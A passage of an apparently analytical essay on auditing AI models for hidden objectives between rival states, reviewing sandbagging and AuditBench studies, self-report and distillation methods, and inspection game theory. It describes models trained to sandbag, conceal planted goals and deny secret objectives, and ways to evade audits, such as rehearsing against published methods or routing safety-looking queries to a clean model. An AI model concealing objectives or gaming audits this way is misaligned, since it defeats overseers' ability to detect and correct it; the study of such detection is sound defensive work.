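The auditing team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three benign models. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts misled the team, because the benign models' harmless habits looked suspicious and the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's output. Probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in the activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the harmless habits.

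In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models itself. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the training sometimes improved benign models too. The team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

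Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, the result shows that catching one of two sandbaggers means little when the audit also flags every innocent model. An honest rival would have good reason to resent such an audit. The setting resembles an audit between rivals more than most do, because the red team deliberately trained some models to deceive, as a malicious developer would.

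### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach is to alter the model so that it describes its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of variants of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, to make each variant describe what it had learned. An auditor can attach the add-on to a suspect model derived from the same base and ask the model about its behaviour.

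With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53 per cent, while Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for theirs, so the improvement is six points or one, depending on the comparison. At least one of the answers was correct for 50 of the 56 models, or 89 per cent. That is just below the 90 per cent threshold, but the measure ignores false answers, of which there were many.

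Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate. The add-on tends to produce descriptions of behaviours it was trained on, even for models that lack them. The researchers also tried it on the two sandbagging models from the UK exercise. Some form of sandbagging was described in 33 per cent of these models' answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is some evidence of sandbagging, but the rate is only about twice the background level.

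On a public reconstruction of the 2025 Anthropic model, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it. It never brought out the objective behind them, which was to score well with reward models. An auditor who learned only that the model puts chocolate in recipes might dismiss that as a quirk.

The method does not always transfer to unfamiliar models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried introspection adapters on seven models with different hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Where it was near zero, the models reported wrong behaviours more than 95 per cent of the time.

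Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new add-on for each suspect model on the data that gave the model its behaviour. It detected the behaviour in all seven models and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. But it needs the genuine training data, and a rival could remove the incriminating examples before handing the data over.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, also found that these add-ons perform poorly on models fine-tuned differently from their training examples. Blending the weights of pairs of models to create extra training examples raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. The gain was generally larger when the tested models differed more from the training examples. This matters between rivals because the auditor does not choose how the other side trains its models.

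The best figures come from an easier test. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it secret objectives in its instructions, such as getting a user's email address while tutoring them, and told it to keep them confidential. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, its F1 score, which combines the share of objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true, reached 0.98, which implies that it admitted at least 96 per cent of the objectives. The false alarm rate was between 0 and 1 per cent.

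However, those secrets were written in the model's instructions, not learned in training. A rival that builds an objective into the weights does not have to leave any such text for the model to repeat.

### Interrogating a copy

When a model is trained to imitate another that has learned to hide a behavior, it may pick up the behavior more easily than the hiding. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* to audit 14 of the AuditBench models. They recorded each model's replies to ordinary chat requests and the probabilities it gave to the most likely next words. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama to reproduce both, and questioned that copy instead of the original model.

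When asked the most direct questions, the copies revealed the hidden behaviour in 65 per cent of answers on average at the stage of training when they revealed it most often, compared with 22 per cent for the originals. The researchers then gave another language model three random answers without telling it what to look for. It identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78 per cent of trials with the copies and 38 per cent with the originals. In a separate run, removing revealing examples from the training data made no significant difference, so leakage through those examples does not fully explain the result.

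Prasanna and colleagues also copied a model with nothing planted in it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy appeared to admit the behaviour in at most 1.5 per cent of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, the figure was 16.5 per cent. When pressed for a secret goal, the clean model often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its maker. An auditor looking for commercial bias should therefore expect more false alarms than one looking for, say, political loyalty.

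The gains were much smaller when the models had AuditBench's stronger concealment training or when the copy started from a different base model. The auditor would therefore need a version of the rival's own model from before the suspect stage of training, but the rival might have planted the objective before that version was made.

### Queries, weights and training data

AuditBench's agent succeeded 44 per cent of the time with the best tool that used the weights to read activations, well below its rate with the best tool that only sampled text. A rival could easily block the text tool too by offering only a chat window, because the tool needs the model to continue raw text outside the chat format. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

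Access to a model's weights seems to help auditors more when they retrain the model than when they only read the weights. Retraining exposed the sandbagging model that had been missed, and the self-report methods depend on it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also retrain the model, briefly training it on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour hidden inside it picks it up faster than one that doesn't.

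In Kane and colleagues' first test, ten ways of tricking a model into revealing itself could not distinguish five models with hidden behaviours from five clean ones, but the limited retraining could. It also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the unaltered model they came from, though the researchers had selected these seven partly because their behaviours showed clearly before any retraining. The auditor has to guess roughly which behaviour to test for, and can interpret the result only by comparing it with the result for a model that lacks the behaviour or with how fast the same model learns other behaviours that it probably doesn't hide. Kane and colleagues have not tried the method in a realistic audit.

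An auditor who has several models from other developers can use them as a reference. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) learned a catalogue of internal features from four models and tried to describe a fifth using that catalogue. They treated whatever the catalogue could not describe as suspicious. They planted advocacy for a fictional dessert brand, for the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted objective ranked first among the suspicious features in all six runs, across two models of about 7 billion weights. Two older methods, compared on only one model, did not rank it first.

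Those objectives are easy to separate because they are unlike anything in ordinary models. A slight tilt towards one country's interests would be harder to separate, because many models already express similar opinions. In Qwen, a Chinese model, the method also picked out a group of law-and-order political themes that Wu and Che had not planted. They treat these themes only as a difference from the other four models, but a suspicious government might call them a hidden objective.

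Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also reveal a planted objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for the words whose probabilities shift most. On the 2025 Anthropic exercise, "chocolate" and the programming language Kotlin stood out, and both were subjects of planted biases. The auditor would still have to work out what connects them, and would need a version of the model from before fine-tuning.

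An auditor who can only read a model's answers has one promising method. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a small model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should behave helpfully, and removed any answers that gave this away. He then used a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. He measured whether it assigned the answers a higher probability after a description of a secretly harmful assistant than after a description of an ordinary one.

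Over 30 answers, this separated the two sources with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a random batch from the model with the secret scored higher than a random batch from the ordinary one 94 per cent of the time. Two language models that only compared the descriptions with the answers had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.36, no better than guessing.

The detection rate depends on how high a score the auditor counts as an accusation, so an AUC alone doesn't determine it. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the calculation is the same as for missing plutonium. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about 71 per cent of the harmful batches, and one who accepts 1 per cent would catch about 45 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent threshold. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the intention was in the model's instructions, and the auditor needed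 to have the right suspicion to test.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits limited to queries can miss a secret loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances, and that access to the training data helps auditors detect it. In 2022 cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions about encryption, no practical test can find some of the backdoors a developer could plant in machine-learning models.

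### Which thresholds the measured rates would meet

The table treats each measured rate as the rival's total chance of exposure. The last column omits false alarms, even though they raise the threshold.

| Audit | Detection rate | False alarms | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exercise, 2025 | 3 of 4 teams | not measured | 25% and 50%, on four teams |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | 35.5% | not measured | 25% |
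| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% | not measured | 25% and 50% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models, all tools | 22% | not measured | none |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models | 25%, on two models |
| Shenoy and colleagues, AuditBench | 59% | high | 25% and 50% |
| Prasanna and colleagues, copies | 78%, topic only | 1.5% of answers or less for 12 behaviours, 16.5% for two | 25% and 50% |
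| Amram, 30 answers | about 71%, by calculation | 5%, by choice | 25% and 50% |
| Li and colleagues | at least 96% | 0–1% | all three |

At a detection rate of 58 per cent, an audit deters a rival whose loss if caught would be more than about 0.7 times its gain if undetected. At 35.5 per cent, the loss must be more than 1.8 times the gain, and at 22 per cent more than 3.5 times. A rival in the hardest group would therefore be slightly better off hiding its objective if its loss were exactly three times its gain.

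In the table, only Li and colleagues' method exceeds 90 per cent, and the model could read those objectives in its instructions. Kutsyk and Zieliński found all seven behaviours, but they had the true training data. They also cite another self-report method that detected 96 per cent of cases on a version of the 2025 Anthropic model, but that result covers only one model and one family of objectives. None of these studies reached 90 per cent on many kinds of objectives that were trained into a model and deliberately concealed.

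The rates in the table measure different things. The AuditBench agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right, while the auditors of copied models only had to identify the topic. The blue team had to judge each model, and Amram's method only had to rank two sources. A mutual audit would need a single accusation, stated precisely and backed by evidence that third parties accept. Most of these rates would be lower by that standard.

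An automated auditor's results can also depend heavily on its settings. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a program in which one model invents a test scenario for another and further models score the behaviour. They planted no objective and varied only the background material given to the auditing model. In one pairing, the average score for cheating on programming tasks, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to imitate. In another, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of earlier tests. Scores for two other behaviours showed no consistent change. Two honest auditors using the same tool could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a detection rate measured with one setup may not hold for another.

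Researchers planted every objective counted in the table, mostly by briefly fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training leaves a small, recognisable trace, and that objectives which emerged more diffusely might be harder to find. Several of the methods worked on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the systems that a state would be most tempted to corrupt. Llama, with 70 billion, is one of the largest models in these experiments.

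The effort put into hiding was also small. The sandbagging red team had three or four members, whereas a government could assign hundreds of people to concealment and rehearse the audit. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model reliably plans how to evade an audit, so these experiments have mostly measured how well auditors find objectives that models have simply learned not to talk about.

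The auditors had modest resources too. AuditBench's investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and the blue team had 240 person-hours in total. A state with stronger models and months to work would probably find more, but no experiment has yet matched a well-funded auditor against a well-funded concealer, so it's unknown how much more.

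## How do separate audits add up to an overall chance of being caught?

On the AuditBench models, average detection rates for a single audit ranged from about 22 to 59 per cent. But an auditor can examine the same model again, try another method, search the training records or talk to the developer's staff. How much these extra checks raise the overall detection probability, *p*, depends on whether the audits miss the same things and on how well the rival can prepare for them.

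### Audits that share a blind spot

Suppose one audit finds a hidden objective 40 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, so that one miss makes the next no more likely, three audits all miss with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22 per cent. Together they catch 78 per cent. For *n* audits with detection rate *d*,

*p* = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

But the misses may have a common cause. Suppose the method cannot see half of all hidden objectives and finds the rest 80 per cent of the time. One audit still catches 40 per cent, so an auditor who has measured only the average can't tell the two cases apart. Three audits, however, now catch only 50 per cent. If *s* is the share of objectives that the method can see and *v* is how often it finds those,

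*p* = *s* × (1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*)

and *p* can never exceed *s*.

| Number of audits | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if the method can't see half of the objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 50% |

If a rival would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by going undetected, deterring it requires a detection probability above 50 per cent. Two independent audits are enough, but with the blind spot no number of audits is, because the overall chance of detection approaches 50 per cent without exceeding it.

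The AuditBench results fall between these two cases. In ordinary chat, the agent detected the concern for animal welfare 94 per cent of the time and the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes 27 per cent of the time, an average of about 60 per cent. If each run had a 60 per cent chance of detecting either behaviour, three runs would detect it 94 per cent of the time. If each behaviour keeps its own rate, three runs almost always detect the concern for animals but detect the habit of agreeing only about 60 per cent of the time, an average of 80 per cent. Repeated audits may never detect some objectives. Even with the introspection add-on, six of the 56 models never gave a correct answer.

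Using a different method can catch more than repeating the same one. Suppose a second method covers the half of planted objectives that the original misses, and also finds 80 per cent of what it covers. One audit with each method catches 80 per cent of planted objectives, compared with 48 per cent for two audits with the original. An auditor adding a method should therefore look for one that finds the objectives its current method misses, even if the new method's average detection rate is lower.

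### What rehearsal does to the odds

The rival doesn't have to choose its objective blindly, as it has so far, because it can run any published audit method on its own copies before the auditor arrives. If a method can't detect half of all hidden objectives and the rival learns which half, it will choose one of those objectives. The method's average detection rate is still 40 per cent, but its chance of catching this rival is zero.

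A rival can also choose between versions of a single objective. Suppose an audit always gives the same verdict on the same model, and catches 90 per cent of the versions the rival might train. On average the rival needs ten attempts to produce a version that passes. Each attempt requires some fine-tuning, which takes little compute compared with training the original model. The auditor believes it has a 90 per cent chance of finding the objective, while the rival already knows that the audit will miss it.

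AuditBench's automated investigator gives different results from run to run, so a rival couldn't be certain of the outcome. But the rival could run it 100 times on each version of its AI and submit the version exposed least often. If the detection rates for ten versions ranged from 10 to 70 per cent and averaged 40 per cent, an auditor who expected the average would have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the hidden objective.

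Rehearsal can also help the auditor. If a rival can't produce a version that passes, it knows that hiding the objective would lead to exposure, so it gives up before the auditor has to catch it. Against a rival that rehearses, whether a published audit lets *any* version through matters much more than how many versions it catches.

Cankaya points out that a cheater that has practised on a replica of the checks must still get past every layer at once. This is reassuring only if the replica lacks some of those layers.

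### What a rival cannot rehearse

The auditor can keep some of its tests secret so that the rival can't practise against all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's large-scale AI projects, suggests that the parties might vet some methods openly and keep others confidential, so that both kinds deter. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), which models audits such as a hospital's checks on staff who open patients' records, instead follows the computer security rule that a method should work even when the adversary knows it.

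Secret tests also become less useful with use, because an auditor who runs them on the rival's computers may reveal them. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster". The auditor supplies and guards the chips, while the rival controls the building around them and checks everything that leaves. The rival's weights go in and little more than a verdict comes out. But even a verdict helps a rival that is cheating. If it can resubmit a model after a failure without penalty, it can keep changing the model until it passes. On average, it would need less than one extra submission to get past a secret test that catches 40 per cent of versions.

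The auditor can also store the model and its records and examine them again when better tools exist. Baker and colleagues suggest that this might deter violations that take a long time, even if the rival knows that today's tools are unreliable. A rival can rehearse against this year's methods but has to guess what later ones will find. In the UK sandbagging exercise, retraining exposed a model that the same team had missed with its earlier methods. If today's audit finds 20 per cent of hidden objectives and each yearly re-examination finds 15 per cent of the rest, almost 65 per cent will have been found after five years. New methods can also remove blind spots, which repeating an old method can't do. But a discovery counts towards *p* only if it comes in time for a penalty.

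The records have to be kept safe for years, and the rival won't want the auditor to hold its weights. In Cankaya's design, the rival stores them and the auditor keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash), a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the rival later handed over a cleaned-up model, its fingerprint wouldn't match. The rival could still destroy the original and claim an accident, so the agreement would have to treat missing records as a breach.

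Random selection is also hard to rehearse for, provided the draw takes place after the rival has handed over its records. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which the auditor picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, re-runs the training between them and sees whether it gets approximately the same result. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments between snapshots and the auditor re-runs 50. If the rival has falsified 100 segments, the auditor will almost certainly find one. If it has falsified only two, the chance is about 10 per cent, so the rival can reduce its risk of being caught by keeping its violation small.

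Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They focus on computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they say that verifying a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data is within their scope but verifying one about all of it may not be. A hidden objective may need only a tiny part of the data. A cheat could also join records from two training runs, leaving a discrepancy only at the join, and a random sample of segments would probably miss it. They propose running a test that takes little computing on every segment, such as checking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

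The auditor can also require the rival to start training from random weights and feed in the data in a random order that both sides can verify. This defeats attacks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence of examples. It doesn't suit methods in which the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences.

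### People who know

A rival can't test in advance whether its own staff will report a violation. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could report some kinds of violation, such as data centre staff. If *n* people know about a violation and each would independently report it with probability *r*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

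| People who know | Chance of a report if each has a 1% chance of reporting | Chance of a report if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |

Hiding an objective may need only a few of these people. The red team in the sandbagging exercise had three or four members. A government could also choose them for their loyalty and watch them closely. That would lower *r* for all of them at once, so their decisions to stay silent would be no more independent than audits that share a blind spot.

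Baker and colleagues propose ways to raise both numbers. The rival would regularly send all relevant employees to a building secured by the auditor, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had talked. There, employees would privately check the developer's declarations about their own work. An employee who knew nothing about a violation might still notice that the declared training code was not the code the team had used, so *n* could include people who were not involved in the violation.

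Rewarding informants could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines they help bring about, and paid out $600 million in 2023. Payments tempt people to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for those that someone else can confirm. They warn that a determined rival might still avoid detection through secrecy and loyalty, and that automating AI research would leave fewer people who could report violations.

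Interviews might expose staff who lie badly, and intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the rival's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has rehearsed the published audits until they find nothing. Secret tests would still catch it 20 per cent of the time, later re-examination 15 per cent and a whistleblower 5 per cent. If each method's chance of missing the rival is independent of the others, the combined chance of catching it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 35 per cent. This deters a rival that would lose more than about 1.8 times as much if caught as it would gain if not caught.

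### Showing one model and running another

None of this helps if the rival submits a clean model for audit and runs a different one. If the auditor receives the weights and runs the model on its own machines, it can rule this out by comparing the fingerprints of the audited file and the file in use. But if the rival runs the model in its own data centres and users only send it requests, the auditor needs evidence of what those machines are running.

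In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that one of the main difficulties in verifying evaluations is making sure the evaluators have the right model. Baker and colleagues split verification into four checks. The auditor must confirm that declared computing work happened as declared, that declared models have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. An audit for hidden objectives covers only the second check.

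Their six layers of evidence are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They consider the layers largely independent and argue that each could carry out all four checks if fully implemented. If six independent layers each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one caught it would be 88 per cent.

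For hidden objectives, that figure is too optimistic. The technical layers would provide several ways to establish which model ran, but the auditor would still need a test that recognises the objective in it. If every layer used the same test, an objective which that test missed would get past all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest using different test data as a backup, but otherwise treat test quality as out of scope. An insider who helped plant the objective would know about it without a test, so the staff layers may add more to the chance of detection than the technical ones.

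The sensors would supply the figures used to account for computing time. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use varies from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task and the software, which makes it difficult to estimate how much work the chips did. The accounts also wouldn't reveal that the secret model had been swapped in for the clean one if both were the same size and answered the same requests, because they would use about the same amount of computing.

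An auditor could catch the swap by picking recorded requests at random, running them through the audited model and comparing the results with the recorded answers. Suppose the rival uses the secret model for one request in 100,000, and the auditor checks 10,000 requests a day. The chance of checking at least one of the secret model's answers is 10 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent after a month. Repeated checks help here because each sample is drawn independently and a mismatch is easy to recognise. If the rival uses the secret model for only one request in 100 million, perhaps those from a single ministry, the chance after a month is 0.3 per cent.

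The comparison requires the audited model to give the same answer twice, which large models often don't do. Baker and colleagues propose that the rival record its random settings, repeat whole batches of requests together and use whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences. They also warn that the rival's code could make the swap by sending anything that looks like a safety question to a safer model. Re-running that code would reproduce the deception exactly, so the auditor must inspect the code as well as the weights.

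Cankaya's 2026 design aims to do this without any chip that both sides trust. When the auditor challenges one of the fingerprints recorded from the network cables, the rival feeds the matching data into a sealed area inside its data centre, where each side re-runs the computation on its own equipment. If the auditor doesn't trust the fast chips doing this work, it can give them the inputs but withhold the answer the rival claimed, so that rigged chips can't just repeat it. The rival checks everything that leaves the sealed area, so that no secrets leak out with the verdict.

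The design assumes the monitored machines have no other way to communicate, so someone has to guard them and block signals sent by radio or through the power lines. It also assumes the auditor knows about every data centre. Cankaya calls finding them all more a political problem than a technical one and leaves it aside. The method is easier to apply to answering requests than to training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data and the monitored area might have to cover a whole cluster.

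Baker and colleagues rely on more kinds of evidence, but several depend on equipment that nobody has built or properly tested. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's products. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", and conclude that most verification methods need years of research. Of the methods in these plans, governments could use whistleblowers and interviews soonest.

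### Models that nobody declares

A rival could also train a model in secret and never submit it for audit. Since only a few companies make AI chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding hidden data centres. They also conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, because training methods increasingly let many small sites work together as one large one.

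Chip tracking would make it hard to build a large secret model from scratch. It would help less against a rival that copied a declared model and fine-tuned it on a few chips that the tracking missed. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so that the model's weights can't leave, then monitoring the site closely. This would work only if the rival accepted such security on its own model and couldn't get around it.

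A rival might also divide the work, taking some computing time from a declared data centre and the rest from a hidden one, so that neither violation is large enough to be noticed. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin, for example searching each place for violations half as large as the one that matters.

### Dividing inspections between routes

Adding checks to one route raises the chance of catching a rival who uses it, but does not help if the rival takes a different route. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a verification system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. Their estimate does not account for some routes being worth more to the rival than others, and a rival will use a well-watched route if the gain is large enough.

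Blocki and colleagues include both considerations in their audit game. The auditor has a limited number of inspections and commits in advance to how likely it is to inspect each target. The rival sees these probabilities and attacks the target that pays best, or commits no violation if none pays. In their model, inspecting the right target always reveals the violation. Allowing for imperfect detection, a route with gain *G*, loss *L*, detection rate *d* and inspection probability *q* is worth on average

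*G* − *qd*(*G* + *L*)

Suppose the rival can hide an objective in two ways. It can plant the objective in the model it submits, which gains it 4 if it isn't caught. A model audit detects this half the time. Or it can submit a clean model and swap in another, which gains it 3 if it isn't caught. A deployment check detects this 80 per cent of the time. If caught either way, the rival gains nothing and loses 12. If *q* is the chance of the matching inspection, planting is worth 4 − 8*q* on average and swapping is worth 3 − 12*q*.

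| Model audits per 100 releases | Deployment checks per 100 releases | Value of planting to the rival | Value of swapping to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −0.8 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 41 | 19 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

If the auditor has 60 inspections and uses them all for model audits, it deters planting completely but leaves the rival free to swap. An even split makes swapping unprofitable but leaves planting worth 1.6 to the rival. The rival gains least when both routes are worth the same, which happens with 41 model audits and 19 deployment checks. If one route would do the auditor much less harm, the auditor can move an inspection or two so that the rival slightly prefers that route.

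At 75 inspections, the rival breaks even on both routes, with a 25 per cent chance of exposure for planting and 20 per cent for swapping. Slightly more inspections on each route would deter the rival. An auditor that aimed for equal chances of exposure would use more inspections than necessary, because swapping gains the rival less, so a lower chance of exposure is enough to deter it.

Blocki and colleagues prove that the auditor's best plan generally makes every route it inspects equally attractive to the rival, and leaves a route uninspected if it would still be no more attractive than those. Suppose the rival has another route that gains it 0.5. With 60 inspections, the auditor should leave that route alone, because planting and swapping are both worth 0.72. With 75, planting and swapping are worth less than 0.5, so the other route becomes the rival's best option. If an inspection of that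 route works 40 per cent of the time and the loss is again 12, deterring the rival there takes about 10 more inspections per 100 releases.

The example also assumes that any inspector can do any job. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to inspectors who can each check only some of the targets. For example, specialists who study neural networks may not know how to examine network traffic. If the auditor has staff for 30 model audits and 45 deployment checks, it can do 75 inspections in total, but planting is still worth 1.6. Training more people to audit models would lower that value, but hiring more network-traffic specialists would not.

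A route that nobody can inspect limits what inspecting the other routes can achieve. Suppose the rival could gain 2 by running a corrupted model from a data centre that the auditor cannot find. About 33 inspections per 100 releases reduce the gain from planting and swapping to 2 as well. If the auditor carries out 75 inspections, the other 42 make those routes even less attractive, but the rival still gains 2 by using the hidden data centre. The auditor would do better to spend the money for those 42 inspections on tracking chips or rewarding informants.

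## What if an honest rival fails the audit?

The thresholds so far assume that an honest rival never fails an audit. Real audits do produce false positives. In the UK sandbagging exercise, for example, the auditors accused all three benign models. An auditor who has promised to penalise every failed audit will therefore sometimes have to penalise an honest rival.

### Two errors and one cut-off

Avenhaus and colleagues build their model on a statistical test in which the auditor must decide whether the rival complied or hid something, using evidence that fits both possibilities to some degree. Suppose the audit produces a suspicion score, and the auditor raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. Models with hidden objectives score higher on average, but some clean models score high too. A lower cut-off catches more hidden objectives but also accuses more honest rivals, and only a better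 test can improve both rates.

Suppose that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are 1.535 standard deviations apart. (Avenhaus and Krieger use 1.5 in an illustration.) If the auditor puts the cut-off *z* standard deviations above the average clean model, then

*a* = 1 − Φ(*z*) and *d* = Φ(1.535 − *z*)

where Φ(*x*) is again the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A cut-off at 1.28 gives a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and a detection rate of 60 per cent.

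Researchers often set the false-alarm rate at 1 or 5 per cent by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger think this may be acceptable in medicine or biology but not in international safeguards, where false alarms harm both sides. They want the inspectorate to choose the rate that serves its aims. They admit that this requires knowing both sides' gains and losses, which is why nobody has yet done it in practice.

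### The threshold with false alarms

Let *h* now be what a false accusation costs an honest rival. If the auditor checks every model, complying is worth −*ah* on average instead of zero. Hiding is still worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, so it stops paying when

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* < −*ah*

which rearranges to

*d* > (*G* + *ah*) / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain is 1 and both the loss and the harm from a false accusation are 3, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the threshold from 25 to 32.5 per cent. The 60 per cent test is still well above that. If the auditor checks only a share *q* of models, the condition becomes *q* > *G* / (*d*(*G* + *L*) − *ah*), and the auditor has to check 48 per cent of models, up from 42 per cent without false alarms.

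The table moves the cut-off of this one test and leaves everything else alone.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 46% | 29% |
| 10% | 60% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 76% | 40% |
| 40% | 90% | 55% |

At the scientist's conventional 1 per cent, the test protects innocent rivals very well and deters nobody.

A false-alarm rate can also be too high. Suppose that everyone who fails the audit pays the same fine *F*, and that a cheat keeps what it gained. The cheat's net loss is then only *F* − *G*, while an innocent rival loses the whole of *F*, and the condition becomes

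(*d* − *a*)*F* > *G*

For a given fine and gain from cheating, deterrence depends only on the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If the fine is twice the gain, the gap must exceed 50 percentage points, which happens with this test only when the false-alarm rate is between 10 and 40 per cent. Below that range, the test misses too many cheats. Above it, an honest rival is so likely to be fined that it might as well cheat. The largest gap the test can achieve is about 56 points, so no cut-off deters cheating if the fine is less than about 1.8 times the gain.

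A similar condition applies to the solver in Agarwal and colleagues' training game. Its incentive to answer properly depends on the penalty for a bad verdict multiplied by the difference between the auditor's true-positive and false-positive rates.

Avenhaus and Krieger find a similar pattern in a more detailed model, where the inspected party also gains more the longer a violation lasts. Depending on the payoffs, that party complies once the false-alarm rate is high enough, only between two rates, or at no rate. They infer from related games that if the inspector picks the rate without announcing it, the equilibrium probably involves some cheating. If the inspector announces the rate first and is bound by it, the inspected party complies as long as some rate can deter it.

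### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that 10 of 100 rivals have hidden an objective in their AI models. An audit that detects 60 per cent of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest rivals would flag 6 of the 10 guilty rivals and 9 of the 90 honest ones. Of the 15 flagged, 6 are guilty, so a rival that fails the audit has a 40 per cent chance of being guilty. That is four times the chance before the audit, but the rival is still more likely to be honest.

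An alarm multiplies the odds of guilt by *d*/*a*, which is 6 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9. With the cut-off at 1 per cent false alarms, the multiplier is 21 and an alarm means a 70 per cent chance of guilt, but, as shown above, this setting doesn't deter. With a flat fine, deterrence depends on the difference between *d* and *a*, while the strength of an alarm as evidence depends on their ratio. The cut-off that is best for one is usually poor for the other.

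When deterrence works, an alarm is even weaker evidence of guilt. If the threat of a penalty cuts the share of corrupted models from 10 per cent to 1, the same audit correctly flags 0.6 models in every 100 and wrongly flags 9.9, so a flagged model has a 6 per cent chance of being corrupted. O'Neill's proof about more thorough verification schemes depends on the same effect.

A second, different test can help. If the auditor accuses a rival only when two independent tests of this quality both raise an alarm, detection falls to 36 per cent and false alarms to 1 per cent. That detection rate is still enough to deter, because the threshold is now about 26 per cent. If 10 models in 100 are corrupted, 80 per cent of accusations will be correct. But false alarms can have a common cause, just as misses can. In the UK exercise, the same harmless habits misled both the people reading transcripts and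 the probes.

### Penalising a rival that is probably innocent

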